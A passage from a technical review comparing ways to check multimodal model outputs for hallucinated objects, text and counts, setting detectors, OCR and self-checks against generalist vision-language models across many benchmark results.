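Overriding the model's answer with the detector's discards any useful information in it. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the detector to shift the model's answer. It also uses a known weakness of open-vocabulary detectors, their sensitivity to wording, as evidence. If the picture contains a van, a detector should find it in the same place under several wordings of the query.

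Their method sends four queries to OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary detector from 2022: "van", "a photo of van", "an image containing van" and "van in the scene". It keeps the best box for each and computes two numbers. The first, A, is the average score of the four best boxes. The second, B, measures whether the boxes agree. The method links any two boxes whose shared area is at least half of the area they cover together, takes the largest linked group, and multiplies three quantities:

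B = (share of the four queries in the group) × (average overlap within the group) × (how clearly each best box beats the runner-up)

The final score is S = √(A × B), which is low if either number is low. Suppose the average score A is 0.43, three of the four boxes (a share of 0.75) overlap by 0.8 on average, and the margin over the runner-up contributes a factor of 0.7. Then B is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.42, and S is also about 0.42. If the four boxes were in four different places, the method would set both the share and the overlap to 0.25. B would then be 0.04 and S about 0.14, even though the detector's confidence would be the same.

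For yes/no questions, the method starts from the model's own preference for "yes" over "no" and adds λ(S − τ), where τ is a cut-off and λ sets how much the detector counts. A model that is very sure of its answer can therefore keep it. Ren and colleagues tested three fairly old models, the newest of them from 2023. The table gives accuracy on POPE, averaged over three collections of photographs and sorted by how well the model did alone:

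| Model and setting | Model alone | With the detector | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, adversarial | 64.76% | 77.18% | +12.42 |
| mPLUG-Owl2, adversarial | 67.80% | 80.78% | +12.98 |
| MiniGPT-4, popular | 70.50% | 83.69% | +13.19 |
| mPLUG-Owl2, popular | 71.83% | 84.58% | +12.75 |
| MiniGPT-4, random | 76.06% | 85.82% | +9.76 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, adversarial | 79.91% | 83.08% | +3.17 |
| mPLUG-Owl2, random | 80.33% | 88.10% | +7.77 |
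| LLaVA-1.5-7B, popular | 84.76% | 86.57% | +1.81 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, random | 90.33% | 88.54% | −1.79 |

The gain shrinks as the starting accuracy rises, and becomes a loss somewhere between 85% and 90%. A better model has fewer errors to fix, which explains smaller gains but not a loss. Ren and colleagues suggest that the method overcorrects at this level, rejecting real objects for which the detector has only weak evidence. Unlike the best possible combination, this one can do worse than the model alone, because λ stays the same however accurate the model already is.

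The weight given to the detector, λ, matters a lot. On one collection's adversarial questions, setting λ to 2 fixed 240 of LLaVA's errors and caused 109 new ones. Raising λ to 5 cut the net gain from 131 to 86 and recall from 84.93% to 72.13%. The net gain of 131 at a λ of 2 raised accuracy by 4.37 points, which implies about 3,000 questions. At that setting, the detector therefore fixed 36% of LLaVA's errors and spoiled just under 5% of its correct answers. By the override formula, those rates improve accuracy only for a model that is wrong more than about 11.5% of the time. LLaVA's error rate in the random setting was 9.7%, so a loss there is about what the formula predicts, although the questions and λ were different.

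The repeated wordings account for less than half of the gain. On the same adversarial questions, LLaVA scored 77.73% alone, 80.20% with a single query to the detector, and 81.97% with the full method.

There are two reasons for caution about the top of the table. First, POPE's labels contain mistakes. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) scored LLaVA-1.5-7B against both the original labels and a set corrected by other researchers. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of "yes" answers that are right, was 85.8 with the original labels and 90.6 with the corrected ones. That difference is larger than any of the changes for LLaVA in the table. Second, the method did help on a small test of object presence, raising LLaVA's already high score from 96.67% to 98.33%, though this is a difference of only one question in 60.

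### A generalist that weighs the evidence

UNIHD (Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the tools' findings to a generalist model that also receives the image, whereas Woodpecker gives them to a text-only model as facts. For each claim in the text, the generalist writes a query for every tool that could help and "none" for the others. The tools then run in parallel, and the generalist uses their output and the image to label each claim as hallucinated or not and explain why.

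UNIHD uses Grounding DINO to look for objects, a text reader for signs and labels, and a web search for facts about the world. A generalist vision-language model answers questions about attributes and also gives the final verdict, so UNIHD relies on that model's judgment, supplemented by evidence from the other tools.

To test UNIHD, Chen and colleagues built MHaluBench, which has 200 image descriptions, 200 answers to questions about images and 220 generated images, with a human label for every claim. They compared UNIHD with what they call a self-check, in which the same generalist model judges the claims without tools. The name is misleading because the claims came from other models (mPLUG, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 for text, and DALL-E 2 and 3 for images). The experiment therefore measures how much tools help a strong model judge weaker ones, which is the reverse of the oversight problem.

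The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for false claims and true claims. The two examples are complete worked cases placed in the prompt.

| Judge and material | No examples | Two examples | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, written text | 62.28 | 74.74 | 77.39 |
| GPT-4V, written text | 74.97 | 79.08 | 81.63 |
| Gemini, generated images | 52.99 | 71.58 | 75.38 |
| GPT-4V, generated images | 75.45 | 80.67 | 85.82 |

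Tools added between 2.6 and 5.2 points to the two-example check. The two examples alone added between 4 and 19, so for Gemini, the weaker judge, better prompting added several times as many points as the tools. GPT-4V gained about as much from tools as Gemini on text and slightly more on images. This is consistent with the POPE results, because better models there made fewer errors for the tools to find, while both judges here checked the same errors by the same weak models.

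On written text, tools raised GPT-4V's catch rate from 80% to 85% and left its false alarm rate at about 22%. On generated images, the catch rate rose from 75% to 87% and the false alarm rate from 13.5% to 15%. Tools therefore help mainly by making the claims that pass more reliable. On written text, passing GPT-4V's check divides the odds that a claim is false by 3.9 without tools and by 5.3 with them. Letting the check override a model would help only if the model is wrong about 21% of the time or more, because the check rejects more than a fifth of true claims. Tools hardly change that threshold.

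Tools helped most with text in images and facts about the world, and hardly helped with attributes. Some failures came from wrong tool output, while in others GPT-4V did not change its first answer despite correct evidence.

Chen and colleagues then used UNIHD with GPT-4V as the reference for ranking several generalist models, including GPT-4V itself, which had the lowest hallucination rate in most conditions. The ranking broadly agreed with public leaderboards. However, judges tend to favour models that make mistakes similar to their own, so the ranking may have favoured GPT-4V.

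### Asking the model again

Wang and Lai test a true self-check. When a model names an object in a description, they show the same model only the image and ask, for example, "Is there a toaster in this image?" They test four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on photographs from the COCO and AMBER collections.

When asked about objects they had hallucinated, the two models Wang and Lai examined most closely, LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, denied between 44% and 62% of them. The four models tested wrongly denied only 1% to 9% of real objects. The text a model has already written only partly explains why it describes objects that it then denies. When Wang and Lai added the unfinished description to the question, the share of hallucinations that the models affirmed rose by 6 to 10 percentage points, but the models still denied most of those they had denied before.

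The probability that a model gives to "yes" contains more information than the answer alone. Wang and Lai measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real object gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen hallucinated one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The two models reached 0.90 to 0.95 without training for the task. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the other two, scored 0.93 to 0.95 when it answered directly but only about 0.80 when it reasoned first.

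A self-check, like a detector, needs a different threshold for each model. To reject 35% of object mentions in both cases, Wang and Lai had to set the minimum probability at 0.75 for LLaVA and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

Ren and colleagues report the same measure for their detector, and on the descriptions written by LLaVA-1.5-7B it reached 0.846. For the same model on COCO photographs, the self-check reached 0.90. Both teams also removed rejected objects from LLaVA's descriptions of 500 COCO photographs and counted what was left:

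| Check | Share of claims rejected | Descriptions with a hallucinated object | Hallucinated share of object mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, four wordings (Ren and colleagues) | about 30% | 49.4% → 32.8% | 13.8% → 8.2% |
| Random deletion (Ren and colleagues) | about 30% | 49.4% → 43.4% | 13.8% → 12.5% |
| Self-check (Wang and Lai) | about 20% | 50.0% → 30.6% | 14.0% → 7.8% |

The detector clearly did better than random deletion, but the self-check did slightly better still and rejected fewer claims. The detector rejected 464 claims although only 373 were clear hallucinations, so it must have removed true ones too.

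The comparison is not fair, because the two teams used different photographs, and Wang and Lai have the model rewrite its sentence after a rejection, whereas Ren and colleagues only delete words. OWL-ViT is also an old and very small detector. It needs 0.67 gigabytes of memory, compared with LLaVA's 14, and all its queries add only 16% to the running time. A current detector might work better than asking the model again. But on this evidence, an outside tool is not automatically better, even for a model as weak as LLaVA-1.5-7B.

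### What an outside tool could add to a self-check

A tool can still be useful if it catches hallucinations that the self-check misses. When asked, the models affirm the remaining 38% to 56% of their hallucinations, with probabilities that overlap those for real objects, so no threshold on the self-check can separate the two. Whether a detector would catch these hallucinations again depends on their cause. A model may mention a toaster out of linguistic habit or because another object in the image looks like one.

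Some of the missing information is inside the model. Wang and Lai trained a simple scorer on the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while writing. The scorer put 68% to 82% of the affirmed hallucinations among the riskiest 35% of mentions, but only 17% to 29% of the affirmed real objects. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that patterns of attention, the weights a model gives to different parts of its input, carry information even about hallucinations the model is confident in.

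That result is weaker than it sounds because real objects greatly outnumber affirmed hallucinations. LLaVA named 1,232 real and 431 absent objects in 500 photographs. With rates in the middle of those ranges, the scorer would flag about 120 affirmed hallucinations and roughly 270 real objects. Combining the scorer with the self-check raised AUROC only from 0.90–0.95 to 0.92–0.96. A detector would have to beat this to be worth adding, at least for a developer who can read the model's hidden states. An outside auditor usually can't read them but could still use a detector, which needs only the image and the text.

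A checker's effect also depends on which objects it covers. Wang and Lai's standard check covers only the object names on a benchmark's official list. When it rejected "toaster" in one description of a kitchen, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote "blender" instead, which was also wrong but not on the list. Over 500 AMBER photographs, checking only the listed objects removed every listed hallucination that the judges had found, but hallucinations of unlisted objects rose from 153 to 210. With a vocabulary of more than 21,000 nouns, total hallucinations fell from 312 to 9, but the descriptions also lost 24% of the real objects. A detector that checks a fixed list and sends the text back for rewriting could likewise increase hallucinations of unlisted objects.

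Wang and Lai note that rejecting a fixed share of mentions removes more real objects from the descriptions of models that hallucinate less, so they choose the rate separately for each model. The newer models they tested still named many absent objects. Qwen3-VL-8B, whose descriptions are more than three times as long as LLaVA's, named 313 absent objects in 500 photographs, compared with 422 for LLaVA. These counts were made after Wang and Lai had removed some of the scoring script's mistakes.

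Neither team ran a detector and a self-check on the same claims, and neither checked descriptions by a frontier model. The largest model in either study has 13 billion parameters. UNIHD's 2024 comparison comes closest to a direct test, but its judge had not written the claims. The missing experiment would have a current frontier model describe images and judge its own claims, then use a modern detector to check the claims that the model still affirms.

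Suitable data may already exist for some of these experiments. *Seeing is Believing* (2025) contains 3,000 object descriptions written by 18 generalist models. Three people labelled each description for errors in objects, attributes and relations. *OmniHallu* (2026) has 10,000 human-checked samples and extends the approach of Chen and colleagues to video and audio, although tools for audio are less mature.

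Researchers have begun to use frontier general-purpose models where they might once have used a detector. To count hallucinations outside the official list, Wang and Lai had two separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 look at each photograph and judge 9,403 image-noun pairs. Where both runs gave a definite verdict, they agreed 96% of the time. This doesn't show how often they were right, since two runs of one model are likely to share errors.

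## Comparisons of tools and generalist models on the same perception tasks

Wang and Lai used a frontier generalist to judge which objects are in a photograph, which makes sense if the generalist performs at least as well as a detector. In mid-2025 it probably didn't. By autumn 2026, whether it did depended on the task and, for detection, on which detector it was compared with.

### Making chat models produce boxes and masks

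Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, compared GPT-4o and six other chat models with specialised tools. Chat models answer in words, so the researchers broke each task into questions that words can answer:

- For boxes, the model first lists the objects. A program then cuts the picture into a three-by-three grid and asks whether each cell contains part of, say, the sheep. It discards the empty cells and repeats the process on the rest until only the sheep is left.
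- For masks, a simple algorithm divides the picture into patches of similar colour and texture. The model names each patch after seeing it alone, with its surroundings, and within the whole picture.
- For depth, the model compares random pairs of patches and says which is farther away. An optimisation step turns the answers into a ranking of all patches.

Without the grid, when they simply asked GPT-4o for coordinates, its detection score was less than a third as high.

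The usual detection score is average precision (AP). A predicted box is correct if it has the right class and overlaps a true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and AP is the average precision as the confidence threshold is lowered and the detector goes from finding few objects to finding all of them. AP50 requires an overlap of at least 0.5, while plain AP averages the scores for required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95. The score for masks is the same overlap, counted in pixels and averaged over the classes. For depth, δ₁ is the share of pixels whose estimated distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance.

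| Task and score | Specialist | Specialist, same steps as GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, AP50 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 60.6 |
| Boxes, AP | 80.2 | 51.5 | 31.9 |
| Masks, overlap | 65.5 | 60.6 | 44.9 |
| Depth, δ₁ | 0.795 | 0.576 | 0.461 |
| Depth, pairs in the right order | – | 93.0% | 70.6% |

The middle column makes the comparison fair by showing a specialist's results after its output has been coarsened with the same grid or patches used for GPT-4o. The coarse steps explain much of GPT-4o's low AP, but GPT-4o is still well behind the coarsened specialist in every row. The last row is the most relevant to checking a claim like "the chair is nearer than the table". GPT-4o ordered 71% of pairs correctly, compared with 54% when it was given a blank picture.

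The study's best detector, Co-DETR, is a leading model for the photo collection used in the test. But 4M-21, a baseline model trained for vision tasks but not on that collection, reached an AP50 of 59.5, slightly below GPT-4o. A checker in daily use also has to process pictures unlike its training data, so 4M-21 may be the more relevant comparison.

### An image generator with a little extra training

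GPT-4o could also draw its answer as a picture, but Ramachandran and colleagues found that it invented objects and that its outlines did not line up with the photograph. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026), Gabeur, Long and colleagues largely solved these problems for another generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, by mixing a small amount of vision data into its original training data.

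The resulting model, Vision Banana, gives every answer as an image. When asked to mark the skateboard in pure yellow, it produces a picture from which a program can collect the pixels closest to that yellow. For depth, the colours encode distances that a program can convert back into numbers. None of the extra training data came from the tests' own datasets. Vision Banana can still generate and edit images, and people preferred its pictures to Nano Banana Pro's 53.5% of the time for new images and 47.8% of the time for edits.

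Vision Banana averaged a δ₁ of 0.929 on metric depth across four datasets, against 0.918 for Depth Anything 3, the best specialist in the comparison. The lead is about one pixel in a hundred, but it is over a model built only to estimate geometry.

Vision Banana also beat SAM 3 on three segmentation tests. On street scenes with 19 classes, its overlap score was 69.9, against 65.2 for SAM 3. It scored 73.8 against 73.4 on RefCOCOg, where a phrase identifies one object, and 79.3 against 77.0 on ReasonSeg, where the query requires some inference. SAM 3 used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a generalist model, to help with the queries on RefCOCOg and ReasonSeg, and Vision Banana also used it on ReasonSeg.

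These comparisons leave out tools trained on data from the same collection as the test. One such tool scored 84.2 on the street scenes. On SA-Co/Gold, a test from SAM 3's makers for which SAM 3 had matching training data, SAM 3 scored 54.1 and Vision Banana with a small Gemini model scored 47.5. That score is the product of two parts, one for deciding whether the phrase applies to the picture and one for the masks. SAM 3's lead came entirely from the masks (66.1 against 56.0). On presence, it scored 0.82 and Vision Banana with Gemini scored 0.84. Checking "there is a van" requires only the presence decision, so SAM 3 had no advantage for that claim even on a test that matched its training data.

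### The same tasks without the extra training

Vision Banana is not publicly available, so *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (Di, Wang and Xie, 2026) tested ordinary image generators using only a prompt. The test used 500 images from each of 11 collections.

Specialists were still clearly better at geometry. Depth error here is the average difference from the true distance, as a percentage of that distance, after fitting each map's scale and offset to the truth. On indoor photographs, the error was 4.5% for Depth Anything V2 and 12.3% for Nano Banana Pro. On driving scenes, it was 10.3% and 17.7%. None of the generators could reliably draw surface normals, which give the direction each surface faces, although their maps looked plausible.

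The exception was Qwen-Edit-2511, an open generator whose training included depth examples. Its errors were 5.6% indoors and 8.9% on driving scenes. Together with Vision Banana's result, this suggests that generators need some training on measurement tasks before they can match a depth tool, though perhaps not much. Qwen-Edit-2511 was much slower, however, processing 1.5 images a minute on one chip compared with 828 for Depth Anything V2.

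The specialist tools did much worse than the generalist models on stylised pictures. On one standard collection of photographs, the best pipeline built on SAM 3 had an average overlap of 76.1, against 70.7 for Nano Banana Pro. On manga it fell to 18.0, while Nano Banana Pro reached 55.9. On paintings the best SAM 3 pipeline scored 63.5 and Nano Banana 2 scored 82.5. People often ask image generators for drawings, so a checker built on SAM 3 could be weakest on a kind of picture it would often have to check.

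SAM 3's poor results may be partly due to the language model that wrote its queries. Di and colleagues used Qwen models for this and got at most 62.5 on ReasonSeg, compared with the 77.0 that SAM 3 reached with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a different segmentation tool, with no separate query writer, scored only 14.5 on manga, so the query writer is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Frontier models in autumn 2026

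Chat models improved a great deal after GPT-4o. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested GPT-6 Astra and five other frontier models on 34 visual abilities. These are Astra's scores where a dedicated tool was available for comparison:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Dedicated tool |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects | 89.1 | 78.4 |
| Segmentation | 81.3 | 77.0 |
| Outlining organs in 3D scans | 73.9 | 59.4 |
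| Locating a person's joints | 75.2 | 83.6 |
| Locating findings in 2D medical images | 61.5 | 81.8 |
| Sorting cells in tissue samples | 23.8 | 57.1 |
| Locating objects in satellite images | 26.4 | 75.5 |
| Depth (error, lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 3D reconstruction (error, lower is better) | 1.40 | 0.61 |

The tools were still ahead at measuring and in specialist imagery, but the best generalist model had overtaken them at finding and outlining objects in ordinary photographs. Generalists differed widely on object detection, where Qwen 3.8-Max scored 87.0 and Anthropic's Fable 5 only 31.1, so a detector that adds nothing to one frontier model could still be a useful check on another.

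The distinction between tools and generalists has also become less clear. The detector in the first row, Rex-Omni, is a small vision-language model trained to locate things. In the same month, *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) described another, with 4 billion parameters, that beat Astra on crowded scenes. It scored 91.6 against Astra's 86.8 on the combined measure of missed and false detections, at an overlap of 0.5. The generalist may therefore lose its lead in detection once someone trains a better tool.

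Many checkers, however, use older detectors. Yu and colleagues also ran Grounding DINO, the detector in Woodpecker and UNIHD, and split the results into the share of real objects found and the share of boxes that were right:

| Collection | Grounding DINO: objects found | Grounding DINO: boxes right | GPT-6 Astra: objects found | GPT-6 Astra: boxes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects (COCO) | 79.6% | 83.2% | 82.7% | 77.2% |
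| Common and rare objects (LVIS) | 52.6% | 82.6% | 71.4% | 73.9% |
| Crowded scenes (Dense200) | 22.4% | 36.3% | 89.0% | 84.6% |

The old detector is about as good as a frontier model on common objects. On rarer ones it misses nearly half of the objects present, but a larger share of its boxes is correct than of Astra's. Its threshold partly determines this balance. A detection is therefore useful confirmation, but rejecting every claim the detector fails to confirm would reject many true ones. Confirming that an object is present takes only one box, so the share of true presence claims wrongly rejected would be lower than the share of missed objects suggests. This doesn't help with counts, which depend on finding every object. In crowded scenes the detector is not useful for either confirming or rejecting claims.

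Detectors are better at finding objects than at naming them. *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that on four collections of similar-looking classes, the detectors correctly named 24% to 73% of the objects they located. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named 80% to 100%, but it received a crop of each object and did not have to find it. On microscope images of cells, its accuracy without examples fell close to chance. Having a detector locate objects and a generalist model name them is sensible engineering, but it is weaker as oversight because nothing outside the generalist checks the names.

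### Counting

Of the tasks compared here, counting most favours generalist models over specialised tools. Di and colleagues tested CountGD++, a model built for counting, on a varied set of pictures. Its average error was 16.7 objects per picture, compared with 4.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.7 for Claude Opus 4.7. They attribute the tool's result to categories unlike those in its training data. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that vision-language models often match or beat specialised counters if they locate the objects before counting.

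The chat models made some very large errors. Nano Banana 2 instead painted a red dot on every object, and a program counted the dots. On a measure that penalises large errors more heavily, this method scored 15.5, against 19.9 for the best chat model (lower is better).

Another advantage of dots is that anyone can check them. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, found that a model's list of objects can be much more reliable than the total it gives. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 to list every shape in a crowded synthetic scene, with its location, and to state how many there were of each kind. In one scene, the list correctly covered all 173 shapes, but the stated counts added up to 188. Over 50 scenes, GPT-6.1 wrote 20 perfect lists but gave wrong counts with 19 of them. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 wrote 39 perfect lists, all with wrong counts.

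Counting the listed entries with a few lines of code, instead of reading the stated totals, cut the error by 71% to 84%. This check needs no vision. A detector might also have rejected the total of 188, but replacing that total with the detector's count would probably have been less accurate than using the correct list already in the response. The gain was small on photographs with a single kind of object, and counting entries can't recover objects missing from the list.

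### Reading text

For text, Rasheed and colleagues had human readers as their reference. The six frontier models scored between 93.8 and 98.1, and people scored 98.0.

Yu and colleagues compared GPT-6 Astra with PaddleOCRv5, the predecessor of the text reader described earlier, on finding and reading text together. Astra did much better on text in street scenes (48.9 against 25.6) and on curved lettering (53.6 against 25.7), while PaddleOCRv5 did better on scanned receipts (58.6 against 53.6). *GroundingPI* (2026) reports that the gap in street scenes widens to 79.0 against 38.2 when an overlap of only 0.5 counts as a match, so loose outlines don't explain the tool's poor result there.

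Document type mattered just as much in *DISCO* (Benkirane, Goldwater and colleagues, 2026), which compared OCR services from Microsoft and Mistral with three generalist models, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its main transcription score is the character error rate, the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to get the correct text, divided by the length of the correct text. For example, reading "14B" as "148" is one change in three characters, an error rate of 33%.

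On handwriting, the OCR services had an error rate of 9.9%, and the generalists had 15.1% even with a prompt written for the task. On multilingual text in photographs, the generalists did better, with 51% against 319% for OCR. Rates can exceed 100% because a system can output far more text than the picture contains. With a generic prompt, the generalists' rate rose to 204%, so the wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of system. On medical prescriptions, both got about two-thirds of the characters wrong.

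Benkirane and colleagues also tested models on questions about documents. Answering directly from the image worked best for single pages, where 88.0% of responses contained the right answer, compared with 84.1% when OCR extracted the text first. For multi-page documents, using OCR first did slightly better, at 51.7% to 49.8%. None of the three generalist models was a frontier model by 2026, so the results, especially the one on handwriting, may be out of date.

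### Less accurate, but wrong about different things

Average scores don't show whether a tool is right when the model is wrong, which is what matters most for a checker. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) examined this directly for printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic, using five open vision-language models and two traditional OCR systems on 90 Greek and 140 Arabic pages. Of the OCR systems, Kraken had been trained on similar editions, and Tesseract mainly on modern or artificial print.

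Three kinds of error occurred only in the vision-language models. Some got stuck repeating the same text, some inserted formatting codes, and all five occasionally put Latin letters into Arabic lines. When the models misread a whole word, they more often produced a real word, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

The researchers then printed passages with the characters altered or rearranged, so that the correct transcription was nonsense. A system that reads what is on the page should copy the nonsense. The last two columns show how many percentage points this added to the character error rate, compared with the same passages unaltered:

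| System | Greek scans | Arabic scans | Added by altered Greek | Added by altered Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken (traditional) | 4.1% | 3.1% | 2.79 | 2.53 |
| Tesseract (traditional) | 7.5% | 24.6% | 6.05 | 5.65 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 4.1% | 15.4% | 12.61 | 14.26 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 6.7% | 20.8% | 12.62 | 23.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 8.0% | 17.6% | 42.45 | 26.24 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 6.4% | 10.5% | 17.09 | 11.32 |
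| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.1% | 11.3% | 16.85 | 10.55 |

Altering characters reduced the accuracy of all five vision-language models more than that of either traditional system, in both languages. This was true even for Tesseract, which was the least accurate of the seven systems on ordinary Arabic. Changing only the word order made little difference to any system's accuracy.

The models may "repair" nonsense into something likelier, or they may find strange sequences of letters hard to see. To separate the two explanations, Karamolegkou and colleagues measured how much each piece of the transcription depended on the image. For olmOCR, whole-word mistakes in Greek depended on the image less than confusions between similar letters did, as expected if the model was guessing. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the whole-word mistakes depended on the image more, which suggests that fluent mistakes are not always guesses.

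An OCR tool should be most useful as a check on text with no likely continuation, such as serial numbers, prices and markings like "14B". A model that expects a likely continuation will make errors there that OCR does not. But the tool must also be accurate enough on its own for its rejections to be informative. On the Arabic scans, Tesseract's word error rate was 77.8%, so a checker that required an exact match would reject most correct words. Kraken's was 18.2% in Arabic and 11.7% in Greek. Sufficient accuracy here required training on the right kind of document.

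Shi and colleagues also found that checking against a different model caught more of a model's misses than calling the same model twice. They asked models to click on a particular item in a screenshot. Disagreement between two calls to GPT-6.1 exposed 17% of its misses. Disagreement with a cheaper model exposed 61%, though it also flagged more clicks overall. A plain vote among three different models improved accuracy only slightly, missing 12.3% of targets on 600 screenshots, compared with 13.7% for GPT-6.1 alone. Having a model score and compare the candidate clicks lowered the miss rate to 9.3%.

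Giving a generalist model a tool's output along with the original input may not improve its results. *What Does the Model See?* (2026) examines models that classified videos from extracted text, from the frames and sound, or from both. Depending on the model and the data, 1% to 24% of decisions were right only with the text, and 3% to 47% only with the video. Always choosing the input that led to the right decision would have raised the score by 0.07 in the median case, but giving a model both inputs changed it by −0.003. One model, Gemma 4 12B, scored 0.80 with text, 0.75 with video, and 0.75 with both. A generalist may therefore fail to use a tool's output even when it contains the correction the model needs.

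### Claims that no tool tests

Some claims go unchecked only because a particular set of tools lacks a suitable one. No tool tested the word "stand" in the sentence about the red van, but a pose model, which locates a person's joints, could. Pose models still outperformed GPT-6 Astra. Specialist tools for satellite images and tissue samples have larger leads, but a checker built for everyday photographs will not include them unless its builders expect such images.

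Other claims have no tool to check them because nobody knows what the tool should look for. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. On chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the networks' AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. Radiologists generally believe the task is almost impossible.

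The researchers looked for a visible feature that would explain the result but found none. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and build together gave about 0.65. The networks still worked after filtering removed all recognisable anatomy, and in most cases they did nearly as well with one-ninth of the image as with the whole. A detector is unsuited to this task because it needs a recognisable object in a specific location, and the signal is not tied to either.

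The patients' own descriptions of themselves in hospital records confirmed the predictions. The example shows that an image can support a true claim that neither a person nor any existing perception tool can verify by looking. It does not show a generalist outperforming its tools, because these networks were built for a single task. A second network trained on the same records could agree with the first, but it would have learned from the same source. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* cites similar work that predicts smoking and blood pressure from photographs of the retina, and patients' pain from X-rays of the knee.

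Records can show that an answer is correct, but not that the picture supports it. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes a similar attempt with ultrasound videos of the heart. Age and sex were predictable across hospitals. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well, and they seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large patient populations. Such a network can match the records at one hospital and fail at the next. Testing it at several hospitals would reveal that, but when a new patient's record lacks the answer, there is still nothing to check the prediction against.

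## Experiments in which the tool and the model disagree

When a tool contradicts a generalist model, many systems let the generalist decide which answer to use. In UNIHD, for example, the generalist reads the tools' findings and gives the final verdict. In experiments, models have often kept wrong answers despite correct tool output and given up right answers because of incorrect output.

### Wrong answers that survive a correct tool

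In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected photographs of familiar objects and removed one expected part from each, such as the horizontal stabiliser of an aeroplane. They made most of the edits with the image generator Nano Banana 2, discarded failed or unnatural results, and kept 118 images. They then asked ten models whether the part was "clearly visible", "visible but hard to see" or "not visible".

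On the unedited photographs, the models chose one of the two "visible" answers 93% to 98% of the time, so they could recognise the parts. On the edited images, where "not visible" was correct, they were right only 44.1% to 75.4% of the time.

Guo and colleagues next gave the models a simulated report saying that a detector had not found the part. The report was always correct because every edited image lacked the part. The models received it either before their first answer or afterward with a request to answer again.

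| Model | No report | Report before answering | Report after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1% | 57.6% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 47.5% | 64.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 48.3% | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.2% | 61.9% | 52.5% |
| GLM 4.6V | 52.5% | 61.0% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.6% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o | 58.5% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.5% | 72.9% | 76.3% |
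| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3% | 72.9% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 72.0% | 82.2% |

The detector's report raised average accuracy from 56% to about 65%, removing only about a fifth of the errors. A program that copied the detector would have scored 100%. Changes ranged from a gain of 25 points for Qwen 3.5 Plus to two losses of 3.4 points, which amount to four images each and may be due to chance. Five models did better when they received the report before answering, and four did better when they received it afterwards.

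Tools for cropping and adjusting the image helped even less, adding at most about five points for the three models that had them. In one case, a model cropped the picture to where the stabiliser should have been. The crop showed no stabiliser, but the model concluded that the crop had cut it off.

However, Guo and colleagues gave the report only with edited images, where it was true. A model that answered "not visible" whenever a tool reported this would have scored perfectly, but it would also have given that answer, wrongly, for any part the tool missed in the unedited photographs.

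Real detectors miss parts that are present. At its default threshold, the detector OWLv2 correctly reported no part in 83.8% of the edited images, but it also reported none in 52.6% of the unedited images, where the part was present. A "not detected" from OWLv2 therefore raises the odds that the part is missing by a factor of only 1.6. For a second detector, YOLOE, the rates were 97.4% and 92%, so its "not detected" is almost no evidence that the part is missing. It is reasonable for a model to give such a report little weight if the report comes from a real detector.

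Lowering the threshold didn't solve the problem. When OWLv2 found 80.5% of the parts that were present, it correctly reported only 41.5% of the missing parts as missing. In one picture it mistook the hole that water comes out of for the missing drain hole. With the best possible threshold, OWLv2 was right on 65.7% of all images, edited and unedited, and YOLOE on 61.0%. Each of the ten generalist models averaged at least 71% across the two sets without help. At their default settings, however, the detectors mostly missed parts that were present, while the generalist models reported parts that had been removed.

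### Right answers that a wrong tool replaces

In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite case. They took photographs with objects known to be present and inserted a sentence in place of a detector's output. When they wrote that the detector had found the object, Qwen3-VL-30B gave an average probability of 99.3% that the object was visible. When they wrote that the detector had found nothing, the average fell to 14.2%. An instruction to distrust tools that contradict the image raised it only to 46.1%.

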